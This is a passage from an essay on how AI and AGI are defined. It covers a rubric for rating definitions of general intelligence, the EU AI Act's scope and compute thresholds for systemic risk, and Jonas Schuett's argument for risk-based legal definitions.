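- Does it require breadth, across areas fixed before anyone sees the system's performance?
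- Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
- Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that changes apply only to later results?

The ratings are never added up. The approaches of Hendrycks and Chollet do best, with three highs and two partials each. OpenAI's charter gets five partials. A bare claim to outperform humans gets one partial and four lows.

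A separate record covers who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps this record apart from the ratings because a company's definition can be perfectly clear and still be a poor public standard, much as we would distrust a safety rule written by the factory it regulates. Readers can't use the record to show that a definition is wrong, but they can use it to see which part of a claim to check most carefully. For the 2019 agreement, that would have been OpenAI's power to make the decision itself.

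Aguilera Briones accepts that the proposal's ratings depend on its purpose. A forecaster would want a definition tied to measurable trends, and a regulator who wants early warning would tolerate false alarms that a public judge shouldn't. An obvious weakness is that Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and nobody has yet shown that other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this in the paper and discloses a potential professional benefit if governments adopt its ideas.

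Aguilera Briones's most practical concern is for countries that use definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American index receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, although they produce some 6.6% of the world's output. They have little say in the tests that other countries treat as standard. Aguilera Briones thinks they would need enough expertise to challenge a borrowed definition, apply it themselves and refuse a revision that doesn't suit them, but doesn't want each country to write its own tests.

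### Definitions with legal force

Legislators have to define AI clearly enough for companies to know whether a law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The systems must have some autonomy but need not adapt after release. The first draft, in 2021, instead listed techniques, including statistical methods and search, and critics complained that it would cover a lot of ordinary software.

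The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simpler programs, such as a chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules. A machine much like Deep Blue might therefore not count as AI under EU law. Leaving it out would be absurd in a history of AI, but it does no harm in a law meant to protect people's safety and rights.

The line matters more when a program makes decisions about people. Suppose two employers sort job applications by computer, one with a model that learned from past hiring and the other with a points table that a manager wrote by hand. Being wrongly rejected does an applicant the same harm in either case, but the Act's rules for high-risk AI would protect only the one rejected by the learned model. (European laws on discrimination and personal data could still help the other.) A definition that is too broad makes companies pay for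 paperwork that protects nobody, while one that is too narrow leaves people like the applicant rejected by the points table without the Act's protection, though they had no part in writing it. They can read the definition, though, and courts can correct the way officials apply it.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the European threshold, and would slightly exceed it with 17 trillion.

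Developers can calculate the number of operations used in training before they start, whereas the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks require a finished model and a lot of testing. But the number of operations is only a stand-in for dangerous abilities, and it becomes less reliable over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the abilities of a model that took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many two years later, and the new model would not be presumed to pose a risk. The developer also holds the records, so outsiders often have to rely on estimates.

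The Act allows for some of this. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defend such thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. For that purpose, an easy, early measure is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, provided somebody then examines those models more closely.

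In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that laws regulating AI should not use the term "AI" to define their scope. He says a legal definition should cover what the law needs to cover and little else, and should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to last. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. He recommends that legislators instead start from the risks they want to reduce and name what causes them, such as a technique (reinforcement learning), an application (facial recognition) or a capability (physically acting on the world).

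A law can drop the word "intelligent" and name the property it regulates. This would have helped the rejected applicant, because a law about automated hiring needn't depend on how the program works. Such a definition is also harder to bend, because a company can argue for years about whether its product is intelligent but will struggle to deny that it sorts job applications.

Schuett's approach is harder for legislators, because they must know the risks before they write the law. The law doesn't cover a danger that nobody has listed, which is a particular problem with general-purpose models. The European Union compromised by defining AI broadly, attaching most of the duties to a list of risky uses, and letting the Commission add to the list later.
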